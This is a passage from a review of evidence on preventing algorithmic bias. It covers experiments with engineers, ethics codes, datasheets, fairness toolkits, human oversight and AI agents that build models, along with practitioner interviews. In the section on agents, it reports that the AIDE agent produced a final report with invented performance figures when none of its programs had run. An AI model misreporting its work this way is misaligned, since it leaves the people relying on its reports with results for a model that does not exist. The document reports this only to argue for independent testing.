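The guidance was supposed to help with that, but its results were mixed. Engineers who understood it did reduce bias, but most didn't follow it, and the group given the guidance wrote worse programs overall than the group given only the reminder. The comparison between the two groups is the more reliable finding because the researchers assigned engineers to them at random. The engineers who understood the guidance may have been more skilled to begin with, which would explain some of their success.

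The harm from the extra document is surprising, since an engineer who ignored it should have done as well as one who never received it. Some may have lost time reading it, or applied only half of a method and made their results worse. Reweighting can also increase variance even when an engineer applies it correctly. If ten high-scoring women are each counted five times, one unusual woman among them has five times her normal influence on the predictions.

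Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had anticipated some of this in their registration. They warned that programmers might misunderstand the new techniques, ignore them or use them incorrectly, and suggested that companies could gather better data instead. It is therefore unlikely that they thought of this explanation only after seeing the data.

### Averaging two engineers' models

Men's programs were no more biased than women's, but two men's programs tended to make more similar errors. If one man's program overestimated a person's score, another man's was likely to do so as well. An organisation can use this by having two engineers build separate models and averaging their predictions.

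Let each model's errors have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between them, which is 1 if the models always err together and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The variance of the averaged errors is the sum of the two variances and twice their shared part, divided by four:

variance of the mean = (σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

With σ² = 100, a pair of models with a correlation of 0.8 gives a variance of 90, barely better than one model alone. A pair with a correlation of 0.2 gives a variance of 60. These correlations are only illustrations, but they show why a second model helps more when its mistakes differ from the first model's.

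Averaging doesn't remove a bias that both models share. If each predicts women's scores 10 points too low, so does their average. Averaging reduces the mean squared error from 200 to 190 for the similar pair and to 160 for the dissimilar pair, but the bias still accounts for 100 in both cases. Two engineers who work from the same biased dataset are likely to share its main fault whatever their sex, so an organisation can't rely on averaging to correct for faults in the data.

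VentureBeat initially misreported this result as showing that white men were the worst at reducing AI bias. It then corrected its headline and text to say that individuals were about equally biased but that men were more likely to make the same errors. The corrected article concludes that more diverse teams reduce the chance of compounding biases. That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the engineers worked alone and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards. Real teams usually build one model together, and the trial doesn't show whether a mixed team would reach a better model through discussion or defer to its most senior member.

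### How far the results apply

Most of the participants were near the start of their careers, and experienced engineers might make better use of technical guidance. There were too few freelancers to test this, with only about 15 in each group. The researchers had registered a plan to include 200 software developers alongside the students, which would have allowed a better comparison. Students on the same course might also have talked to each other about the assignment. The researchers adapted the design to limit this, but any reminder that reached the control group would have made reminders look less effective than they are.

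The engineers also faced only one kind of bias, sample selection that worked against women. They were predicting performance in a maths test, which the maths scores in their data measured well. Better sampling can't fix label choice bias, where a model is trained to predict a poor proxy for the outcome that matters. Obermeyer and colleagues consider this kind more common, so the trial may overstate how much of the bias in real products better sampling would remove.

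Nobody deployed the programs either. On the ladder of outcomes, the trial reaches changes in the model, and it measures unusually well how the model treats people. It can't show what happens after launch, or when an engineer has to persuade a manager to delay a launch.

Cowgill and colleagues describe the trial as preregistered, which normally means that researchers commit to a plan before they begin. They registered it on 20 May 2019, 17 days after its start date but before the autumn session of the bootcamp. The public plan listed accuracy as the main outcome, which the researchers intended to use to measure bias. In their analysis, they separated accuracy from bias and found that reminders improved one without much improving the other.

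No one seems to have replicated the trial. Cowgill's CV (May 2026) lists it only as a 2020 conference paper. Dell'Acqua's doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (2022), has a chapter on the sources of AI bias and what managers can do about them.

Some related work supports the emphasis on data. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022) used real loan records to simulate the lending decisions that less biased human evaluators would have made, then trained models on the results. It recommends training evaluators to remove their bias and having them assess new borrowers, while a model assesses repeat borrowers, about whom lenders have more information. The study simulates a different problem and is not a replication of the trial, but it illustrates how biased data often come from biased human decisions, so better judgement by loan officers could improve a model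 they had no part in building.

### What organisations control

On the whole, the trial supports changing engineers' working conditions over relying on their personal qualities. Better data helped more than a reminder or technical advice, and the engineers' backgrounds made no detectable difference. An organisation usually decides what data to buy or collect, how long a project may take and what to reward. An engineer can ask for a better dataset but often can't get one. Seven of the practitioners interviewed for *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021) had tried to reduce bias by finding more diverse data. One of them had no systematic way to acquire it, and added new data only when users' needs made it strictly necessary, because each update risked breaking the model.

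Better data could result from an organisational control or from a person's judgement, but they are not themselves a control. In the trial, the researchers knew exactly what was wrong with the biased sample and supplied the representative one themselves. In a company, somebody would first have to discover the fault. An engineer might notice that the women's scores were suspiciously low, or an auditor might be following a rule that every dataset must match the population on certain features. The trial doesn't compare these two ways of discovering the fault.

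The trial also rewarded every engineer for accurate predictions about a representative population, an advantage that many real teams lack. A company whose test data have the same gaps as its training data may reward engineers for a biased model. Testing every product on representative data and basing bonuses on the results would itself be an organisational control. All four groups worked under something close to this control, so the trial can't measure its effect.

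Warnings may have a different effect on people with more authority. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) showed randomly selected business decision-makers arguments that algorithmic bias is inescapable. The arguments led managers to abandon AI in favour of manual review, and to expect more lawsuits and bad publicity. Managers abandoned AI even when it reduced gender and racial disparities, and when engineers could feasibly have made it fairer. Managers can act on a warning in ways that engineers can't, but they may choose the more biased option.

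None of the four groups had an audit, a review board or a checklist. The reminder resembles a single checklist item that nobody has to answer, and the guidance resembles a training handout. Engineers could ignore either, and most ignored the guidance. A fifth group could have had the same biased data and guidance, with a rule that no one could submit a program until its average error for women was within, say, three points of its average error for men. Comparing that group with the one that received only guidance would have tested whether a release gate gets engineers to use a method that most otherwise don't use.

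## Smaller experiments on ethics codes, datasheets, toolkits and AI agents

Smaller experiments cover some of the aids that the trial left out, including a code of ethics, a datasheet and a fairness toolkit. A fairness toolkit is software that calculates fairness metrics and offers methods for reducing differences between groups. Researchers have also studied professionals who review a biased system's advice, and AI agents that build models in place of a data scientist.

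### A code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intends its code of ethics, adopted in 1972, as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant played the lead developer at a fictional company and read 11 vignettes, which were short descriptions of dilemmas at work. Most of the vignettes came from questions that programmers had posted online. For each one, participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

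The researchers told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture. This group saw a short version of the code and a link to the full text. The others heard only that the company had strong ethical standards.

The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any vignette, for students or professionals. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software cut a car's pollution only when it detected an inspection. Judging by the response counts, 21 of the 49 professionals with the code (43%) would have written software to cheat a test, compared with 21 of the 56 without it (38%).

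The study could still have missed a modest effect. With groups of 49 and 56, it had a good chance of detecting a difference on one vignette only if it was at least about 27 percentage points, and correcting for 11 tests raised that threshold. The study would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed the mind of one developer in ten. The control group had also heard about ethical standards, which made the two groups more alike.

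News stories may influence decisions more than principles do. None of the 19 students who afterwards mentioned the Volkswagen scandal had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But the experiment did not control who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may have been more careful to begin with.

This study falls just short of the second step on the ladder of outcomes, someone acting, because participants reported only what they would do. The vignettes spelled out each dilemma, so participants didn't have to notice it themselves. No vignette was labelled as a question of bias. Even so, the result fits the meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites, which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect.

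### Datasheets

A datasheet is more specific than an ethics code because it describes the data an engineer is about to use. Boyd asked 23 machine learning engineers to plan a face recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to spot repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Boyd gave the engineers 171 photographs, picked so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people.

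Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. It stated that the pictures came from a website with mostly white and male users, and that the people in them might not have agreed to this use. The engineers worked for about 25 minutes on their own computers, thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct one about ethical or legal issues.

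| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without a datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Of the engineers with a datasheet, 64% raised an issue unprompted, compared with 33% of those without, a difference of 30 points. This difference could be due to chance. If the datasheet had no effect and the same 11 engineers would have spoken up anyway, random assignment would still have put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. Including splits at least as unlikely in the other direction raises the figure to 22%, well above the 5% cutoff researchers usually use for statistical significance.

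The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −9 to +59 points, so the datasheet might do slight harm, or it might lead more than half of all engineers to raise an issue they would otherwise have missed. A trial would need about 40 engineers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 30 points.

The evidence is even weaker for bias specifically. Five of the 11 engineers with a datasheet mentioned biased training data unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. Most of the datasheet's apparent advantage came from other issues, such as privacy.

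Four of the seven engineers first raised an issue while reading the datasheet, which is some reason to think the effect is real. However, Boyd decided what counted as raising an issue while watching recordings that showed who had a datasheet. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Race and policing may already have been on many engineers' minds, which would have reduced the datasheet's effect.

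By the end of the interview, 22 of the 23 engineers had named an ethical issue, including everyone without a datasheet. The exception was the only engineer who received a datasheet and didn't open it. Many engineers evidently knew about these problems but didn't bring them up until someone asked, so a manager might get much of a datasheet's benefit just by asking. Boyd suggests asking at irregular intervals, because engineers might habitually answer "no" to a question on a regular form.

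Engineers who noticed the same bias proposed very different remedies. Some wanted the faces to match the shops' customers, some wanted them to match the US population, and some wanted equal numbers from every group. One planned to darken pictures of light-skinned people. Another considered this but decided against it because facial features differ as well as skin tone. The four who suggested finding a different dataset all had a datasheet. Nobody trained a model, so the study provides evidence on the first step of the ladder and only a little on the second.

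### Fairness toolkits

A toolkit can do more for a practitioner, because it measures disparities and offers ways to reduce them. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 30 practitioners to develop a model from health-care data and questioned them as they worked. Twenty had already used FairLearn or IBM's AIF360, two popular toolkits. The other ten first worked without a toolkit to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They then took a tutorial on one of the toolkits and used it in a similar task, predicting who would use medical services heavily.

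Before the tutorial, these ten didn't naturally think about fairness. Afterwards they discussed how their models might treat people unfairly, weighed fairness metrics against accuracy and considered remedies. But six of them ran every metric the toolkit offered without asking what each one meant, and declared the model acceptable once some metric, often an arbitrary one, reached a certain value. Four of the nine practitioners with moderate experience of fairness work did the same, as did two of the 11 with the most experience.

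These shares (60%, 44% and 18%) suggest that experience protects people from misusing a toolkit, although the groups are small and may differ in other ways. The kind of experience seemed to matter too. All ten participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose metrics to suit the case. Four others had taken ethics courses that introduced toolkits but raised no harms during the interview. Three people with long experience of machine learning but no fairness training checked, without being told to, how their models performed for different groups. This is some of the better evidence for individual judgement, and it concerns skill at the job more than ethical conviction.

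The researchers' questions may explain part of the improvement. One novice credited the conversation more than the toolkit, and no comparison group did the second task without a toolkit. Balayn and colleagues analysed what practitioners said and did, which showed people noticing possible bias and starting to act on it. They didn't analyse how fair the models were, so the study doesn't show whether a toolkit led to a better model.

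A toolkit can also give false reassurance about label choice bias. The outcome in the second task was use of medical services. If a hospital treated predicted use as a measure of need, it would repeat the mistake of the models that predicted health costs, and the toolkit's error metrics wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Professionals who review a system's advice

Organisations also rely on individual judgement after a product's release, when they ask users to catch its mistakes. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight partly for this purpose. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested such oversight for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Their participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Because these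 professionals use systems rather than build them, the results can't show whether a data scientist would notice bias in her own model.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. They added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. Models trained on the results then predicted how well each applicant would perform. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The "fair" models used neither characteristic.

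Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times and earned money according to the performance of one of the people they chose. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third had advice from a generic model. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

| Advice | Choices by gender | Choices by nationality |
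|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair model | No clear preference | Favoured Germans |
| Generic model | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice, despite the warning. But they didn't follow either closely. Even when a model rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

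They therefore probably reduced the discrimination through their oversight, but without distinguishing good advice from bad. If a system always recommends the man in a pair and its users agree 55% of the time, men get 55% of the jobs instead of all of them. Users who override a fair system equally often will reject good advice just as often.

The EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team that summarised the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim follows from the results, but the second is harder to judge. The experiment had no condition in which a model decided alone, so it doesn't show how much discrimination the professionals removed.

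Incentives may also have played a part. Most participants would have earned more by following either kind of model every time, so correcting the generic one could cost them money. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

Removing two inputs from the models helped women more than warning users did, but it also reduced the models' accuracy, from about 92% to 85% in the banking task. The experiment is near the top of the ladder because it measures disparities in final decisions, but the jobs and loans were part of a game with payments of a few euros.

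### AI agents that build models

In some projects, an AI agent now does the data scientist's work. The agent is a language model set up to carry out a series of steps, here writing code for a machine learning model, running it and trying to improve the result. A doctor with no training in machine learning can describe what she wants in plain words and receive a working program. She may never learn which choices the agent made, so she has little chance to notice a bad one.

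*Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) tested two such agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero. Each had to build a model to distinguish malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using over 17,000 images labelled by skin tone. Each agent made 28 attempts, seven under each of four increasingly detailed instructions.

| Instruction | What AIDE's programs did | What MLZero's programs did |
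|---|---|---|
| Build the model | Ignored the skin-tone labels and measured no disparities | About half used skin tone as an input; none tried to reduce disparities |
| Also be fair towards skin tone | The same | Used skin tone as an input, and rebalanced the data in a way unrelated to skin tone |
| Also keep the gap between light and dark skin small | 3 of 7 measured the gap and tried to reduce it | Much the same, though 2 of 7 reported performance by skin tone |
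| Also consider a list of suggested methods | 7 of 7 measured the gap and tried to reduce it | 2 of 7 gave more weight to some skin tones to balance the groups |

The general request to be fair is similar to the reminder in the engineers' trial, and it had no visible effect on AIDE's programs. Detailed instructions clearly changed what AIDE did, since it measured disparities in all seven attempts with the most detailed instruction and in none of the 14 with the two vaguer ones.

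Even the most detailed instructions did not reliably make the models fairer. Richter and colleagues tested the models on 656 new images, balanced between light and dark skin, and measured the fairness gap as the difference in AUC between the skin tones on which a model did best and worst. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

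The agents' most common remedy was to give more weight to images of under-represented skin tones, but AUC for the darkest skin often stayed close to 0.5. Extra weight can't help much if the model hasn't learned to recognise malignant lesions on dark skin.

The gap alone can also be misleading. A model with an AUC of 0.80 on light skin and 0.52 on dark skin has a gap of 0.28, while one with AUCs of 0.55 and 0.52 has a gap of only 0.03 but is nearly useless for both groups. The third instruction therefore also included a requirement not to sacrifice overall performance.

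Models written by human experts did better on both measures. The fairest used a version of the data without duplicate or faulty images, and its makers chose among successive versions of the model based on both overall performance and the gap. Better data helped here, as it had in the engineers' trial.

AIDE also had a software fault that could stop its programs from running. In some attempts no program ran successfully, but the agent still produced a final report with invented performance figures. An organisation that accepted such a report in place of a bias audit would have relied on results for a model that didn't exist. This is a strong argument for having someone else test an agent's models on data the agent hasn't seen.

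This was an exploratory study of one medical task. Both agents ran on OpenAI models from the spring of 2025, mainly GPT-4.1, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with models from late 2026. Newer models write better code and might well choose better remedies. It is less clear that they would check for bias when the user doesn't mention it, because that depends on whether they treat it as part of the task.

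In a later test, *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to write model-building code for seven tasks, such as predicting creditworthiness. The prompts listed the available information and let the language model choose what to use. On average, the code used a sensitive attribute such as race, sex or age as an input in about 88% of cases. The language models did tend to leave out irrelevant information. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, kept 89% of the sensitive attributes but only 11% of irrelevant ones such as a person's favourite colour.

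Most of these models were fairly small and had public weights, and the newest was GPT-5 Mini, so they don't represent the best models of late 2026 either. The test also measures a risk rather than a disparity. Leaving race out of a model doesn't prevent indirect bias, and an auditor needs data on race to detect it. But when Bui and colleagues checked a sample of the programs by hand, every one used the sensitive attributes to make predictions, not to measure or correct bias.

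### Requirements built into the software

An instruction leaves the agent to decide how to comply. An organisation can instead build the requirement into the procedure that produces the model, as in *FairAgent*, a system built by Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025). A language model examines the data and suggests which groups to protect and which methods to use. The user accepts or changes the suggestions and sets a limit on the gap between groups. The system then automatically searches for the most accurate model that meets the limit.

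Dai and colleagues set the limit at 0.05, with a tolerance of 0.01, and tried five language models on two standard datasets, one about income and one about law students. In all 40 results the final gap was between 0.04 and 0.06. The language model used made little difference to the gap, which suggests that the search controlled it. Of these studies, this one comes closest to a release gate. However, the developers ran the test themselves, and they don't report the gaps before treatment, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

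A program can also meet a limit but predict poorly. One model in the law-student task met the limit with 72.5% accuracy, while the others reached about 90%. A limit of 0.05 on the difference in selection rates may also be too loose. A hiring tool that selected 10% of men and 5% of women would pass, although its impact ratio is only 0.5. Somebody still has to choose a limit that makes sense for the product.

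*Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML* (2026) tests a related approach, making fairness part of the goal in automated model building. In an experiment on three datasets, adding fairness changed both the structure of the finished models and their scores.

AI agents can also separate the builder from the reviewer, as an organisation does when it sets up an audit team. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a second agent that lists the attributes a task needs and rewrites any code that uses others. It reviews the code without looking at test results, so it should catch a program that rejects applicants by religion, but not a skin-cancer model that fails on dark skin because of its training data.

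Claims about such tools depend heavily on the test data. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and Li (2026) compared standard machine-learning methods with methods that use a language model to reduce bias, and found that the standard ones were both fairer and more accurate. Earlier studies had favoured language models largely because their test data was artificially balanced. A company should therefore test a tool on the mix of people the tool will serve.

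### Noticing a bias and changing a model

The aids that helped people notice bias are mostly different from those that changed a model or a decision.

| Aid | Effect on noticing | Effect on a model or decision |
|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics | Not tested | No detectable change in intended decisions |
| Datasheet | Probably helpful, but possibly chance | Not tested |
| Toolkit with a tutorial | Helped novices, though many used it uncritically | Not tested |
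| Warning that advice may discriminate | Not tested | Users still followed the advice |
| Model without gender and nationality | Not applicable | Removed the gender disparity but not the one by nationality |
| General request to an agent | No measurement of disparities by AIDE | No fairer |
| Detailed instructions to an agent | More measurement of disparities | No fairer |
| Limit enforced by software | Not applicable | Kept the gap close to the limit |

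In the table, changing the model or enforcing a limit looks more effective than informing the people who do the work. But the comparison isn't quite fair to the datasheet and the toolkit, because nobody measured the models that people built with them. They also had a harder job, because the other methods start after someone has decided what to correct. Gaudeul and colleagues already knew which two inputs to remove, and a FairAgent user has to choose the groups and the metric before the search begins. If a face recognition system fails on dark skin, a limit on the gap between men and women won't fix it, and someone has to think of checking skin tone first.

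## What practitioners report in interviews and surveys

Participants in these experiments had no launch date to meet or manager to persuade. Interviews and surveys cover those parts of the job, because researchers can ask practitioners what happened the last time they found algorithmic bias in their work.

### A review of 161 studies

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng and colleagues review 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and followed citations until they found nothing new. "Responsible AI" also includes privacy, safety and explainability, so not every finding is about bias.

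Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that qualified for the review. They know the field well, but they are partly assessing their own work. Their conclusions are hard on technology companies, so Microsoft's interests don't seem to have softened them much.

| Method | Studies | What it can reveal about preventing bias |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | How the work gets done, and what people think obstructs it |
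| Surveys | 28 | How common a view or practice is among those who answer |
| Workshops | 26 | What practitioners want from a new tool or procedure |
| Observation at work | 3 | What people do, as opposed to what they say |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | Whether a control changes what people do |

About 1% of the studies are experiments, which makes it hard to compare individual judgement with organisational controls. An interviewee can say that a checklist made her look again at a dataset, but she can't know what she would have done without it. An experiment could test whether the checklist made a difference.

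The 106 interview studies had an average of 27 participants, or nearly 3,000 people in total if nobody took part twice. Adding more interviews wouldn't remove an error that the accounts share, just as averaging engineers' models doesn't remove one that the models share. Deng and colleagues urge researchers to spend less time cataloguing familiar problems and more time testing remedies inside companies.

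### From lone advocates to formal roles

In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers said they had never tested a model for fairness. Those who had were usually responding to a public incident or to one colleague who kept raising the subject. Some found biases by chance. Holstein and colleagues (2019) described teams that looked into disparities only after outsiders had reported them.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, give the most detailed picture of this period. In late 2019 they interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations whose work included responsible AI. Fourteen worked on it alone, and 11 volunteered to do it on top of their official jobs. Most said their employers acted only under outside pressure, above all from the press. Some used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica found out.

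Several organisations set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated models that were about to launch and found possible bias. This is evidence for individual judgement, but the volunteers struggled to fit the work into their performance reviews, and some risked their careers. A few interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020. Later researchers also found that people took on the risk themselves when their employer offered no support, and Deng and colleagues cite many reports of burnout and of co-workers who chose other work.

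From 2023 onwards, interviewees describe more organised efforts to prevent bias. Companies have created posts for responsible AI engineers and ethics specialists, and some teams have a standard process for testing fairness. Some developers now test out of habit, especially where their employer encourages them to learn the tools.

Awareness has grown, although the evidence varies in quality. A 2024 survey by Oldfield and colleagues found that more respondents considered fairness important than in Holstein's 2019 study, but the two studies recruited respondents differently. Vaast's study is more convincing because it interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They reported a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

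Practitioners who are aware of algorithmic bias may still lack the skill to prevent it. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners, including those assigned to responsible AI, lack the necessary expertise or training. In a 2022 study, people who thought a model might discriminate by sex deleted the column that recorded it, which leaves indirect bias in place.

A formal requirement also does not guarantee that anyone does the work well. In finance, recruitment and health care, where discrimination law already applies, organisations often made fairness testing compulsory but rarely assigned people who knew how to do it, a clear case of decoupling.

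### Time and money

More than 120 papers, including the earliest studies and those from 2025, also report that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than building and releasing products. Companies assign engineers to product development first, and fairness work gets whatever time the product schedule leaves. Participants in a 2024 study by Lancaster and colleagues said that unreasonable deadlines were a main obstacle and that they could check for bias only superficially. Managers tended to object when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had even less capacity for this work than large companies.

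This figure is a share of papers, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies neglect the work. A paper may be based on a dozen people, and researchers have repeatedly studied the same few large firms. But the finding has persisted through changes in law, public attention and job titles, so it is hard to dismiss as a problem of the early years.

For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 engineers at seven large technology companies in 2022. The engineers built recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or job advertisements that a user sees. Every company had a fairness team, and every engineer felt a personal interest in fairness and an explicit duty to work on it, but none spent more than 10% of their time on it.

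Engineers who spent ten per cent of a 40-hour week on fairness had four hours a week for a large task. In a typical project, they wrote more than five new fairness metrics because their existing ones didn't suit the product. Some had thousands of groups of users to consider. About half had trouble reusing colleagues' metrics because nobody had recorded what the code was for.

Most of the engineers were neutral about getting more time. One said they understood why the company put other metrics first, and another thought the harm done by a previous employer's platform was "not so 'bad'". Good intentions and a formal duty had led to a modest effort, which the engineers found reasonable. Individual judgement includes deciding how much a problem matters, and people who spend most of the week improving a product's performance may come to give it the same weight as their employer does.

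Nine practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025) made similar complaints about weak enforcement of ethical standards and pressure to work fast. Several wanted binding rules like those in the EU's AI Act. The study adds little independent evidence because it is small and began from a theory that already attributes bias to institutions and power.

### Advice and orders

Yan and colleagues found in interviews that most engineers could decide whether to follow the fairness team's feedback. The engineers normally removed a single input from a model if the team asked, but requests that meant a lot of work led to "another broader discussion".

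The legal team had more authority. "If they said 'no,' then it is a clear 'no'", one engineer explained, adding that the reasons were also clear. The engineers spoke warmly of the lawyers, and several wished the fairness team would give equally definite guidance.

| | Legal team | Fairness team |
|---|---|---|
| When it joins a project | While engineers are gathering data | Usually after the model has gone live for testing |
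| What it gives engineers | Clear rules about which data they may use | Comments, sometimes in unfamiliar terms or about an outdated design |
| Can engineers decline? | No | Usually |

The same engineers, with the same deadlines and employer, obeyed one department and bargained with the other. Neither general resentment of the company nor a lack of concern about fairness can explain the difference. This is evidence for giving a control real authority and bringing it in early.

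The comparison is imperfect because the lawyers had legislation behind them and an easier question to answer. It is simpler to rule on whether a team may use a piece of data than on whether a recommendation is fair. Obedience also doesn't guarantee a fairer product, since a department with complete authority can still enforce the wrong remedy. For example, one of the lawyers' instructions was to leave out sensitive characteristics, which has the same weakness as deleting the column for sex.

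Rakova's project reached a similar conclusion through a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 groups discussed an imaginary company with the problems that interviewees had described. The groups' recommendations included giving people at several levels of an organisation the power to veto a product. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so their support for a veto isn't surprising. Their recommendations show what people who do this work think they lack, but the workshop didn't test what effect a veto would have.

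### How far to trust these accounts

People who agree to an interview about fairness differ from their colleagues, and a small difference in willingness to take part can distort the results. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 practitioners have unsupportive employers. If 4% of those 400 volunteer, compared with 2% of the other 600, the researcher interviews 16 people with unsupportive employers and 12 others. People with unsupportive employers then make up 57% of the interviewees, compared with 40% of all the practitioners.

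Selection bias can also strengthen a finding. People who care about fairness are more likely to volunteer for these studies, and they probably spend more time on fairness than their colleagues. If they spend only four hours a week on it, the average engineer may well spend less. For the same reason, practitioners in general are probably less aware of algorithmic bias than the studies suggest.

Practitioners who worked on a biased product also have a reason to blame their employers, because citing a deadline is more comfortable than admitting they misread a fairness metric. Researchers seldom interview the managers who refused them more time, and who might remember a vague request with no figures.

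Some of the evidence is less affected by this problem. Interviewees have little reason to misreport plain facts, such as whether they have a team, an official role or a fairness department. Practitioners also often report poor training, which counts at least partly against themselves. The people who misused fairness toolkits in Balayn and colleagues' study did so without deadline pressure. The workplace is clearly an obstacle, but interviews probably overstate its importance relative to lack of skill.

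The samples are heavily Western. Deng and colleagues put the share of studies with American participants at about 80% in one passage and 38% in another, but the United States dominates by either count. Only nine of the 161 papers included anyone from Asia. Location affects what practitioners notice. A 2023 comparison by Di found that American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners were more hopeful that it would narrow income gaps between regions. A company that relies on its staff to notice bias may therefore get different results from offices in different countries.

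Most of the studies concern predictive models rather than generative AI, which produces text or images. In the few recent studies of generative systems, practitioners found it harder to say what a fair output would be because these systems can produce almost anything. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study this work at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

### Fairness checklists

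Researchers modelled fairness checklists on the safety checklists used in medicine and aviation. A typical checklist includes questions about whom the system could harm and how to reduce that harm. In 2020, Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with practitioners because they thought people were more likely to use a procedure that suits their work.

At that time, few teams used such checklists day to day. By 2024, Madaio and colleagues had found data scientists and product managers who rewrote the items to suit their products and built them into software they already used. Other researchers reported that some companies required checklists.

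Rewriting a checklist makes it more useful but weakens it as a control. A team that sells a voice assistant should probably add a question about accents. But a team that can add questions can also drop one about skin colour because it seems irrelevant, or one about older users because testing with them would take too long. Yan and colleagues note that nobody has settled how far a team can adapt a checklist before it stops being a common standard. One solution would be to let teams add questions freely but require someone else's approval to remove one.

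An interviewee in one study used checklists to think through a decision and felt more confident afterwards. That confidence is justified only if the checklist included the right question. Practitioners in several other studies worried that, without enough time or staff, their fairness procedures would turn into box-ticking. These accounts suggest that a checklist can prompt someone to notice a problem, but they don't show how often it does, or how often a team completes its checklist and releases a biased product anyway.

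### Whose job is it?

Creating a fairness team might make everyone else less careful. *‘It wasn’t me’* (Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons, 2024) reports an experiment that gives some reason to think so. The researchers randomly assigned 263 programmers in the United States to read one of two short texts. One said that leading experts agree a programmer's job is technical, and that preventing bias is up to specialised teams, companies, governments and superiors. The other said that experts agree programmers share the responsibility.

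The programmers then rated statements such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They also answered questions about whether society should try to make groups more equal.

| Average intention to correct bias | Told it is others' job | Told they share the job | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programmers | 4.72 | 5.36 | 0.64 |
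| More favourable to group equality | 5.61 | 5.70 | 0.09 |
| Less favourable to group equality | 3.71 | 5.02 | 1.31 |

Almost all of the effect came from programmers who were less favourable to equality between groups. Those who were more favourable intended to correct bias whichever text they read. An organisation that relies on individual judgement is therefore relying on some people who will act regardless and others who are influenced by what they hear about their job.

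The experiment had no control group that read neither text, so the second text may have raised people's intentions or the first may have lowered them. If the first lowered them, a company that sets up a review team should tell its engineers plainly that they are still responsible for bias, or they may stop looking for problems. But the first text also claimed that autonomous systems will eventually bear responsibility themselves, so the remark about specialised teams may not have caused the effect.

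The result also measures only stated intentions, in a survey that took about five minutes. The programmers had just read what experts supposedly think, and some may have given the answer that seemed expected. Agreeing to "take corrective action" is easy when there is no deadline and no model to correct. A message about responsibility might therefore change programmers' survey answers much more than their behaviour at work.

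### Review boards

Some companies have set up committees to oversee their AI systems. In 2024, Hadley and colleagues proposed that more companies do so, with committees modelled on the boards that approve medical and other research on people. Deng and colleagues conclude from the studies they read that AI oversight committees are still fairly rare, and that many lack clear authority, money or a place in the development process.

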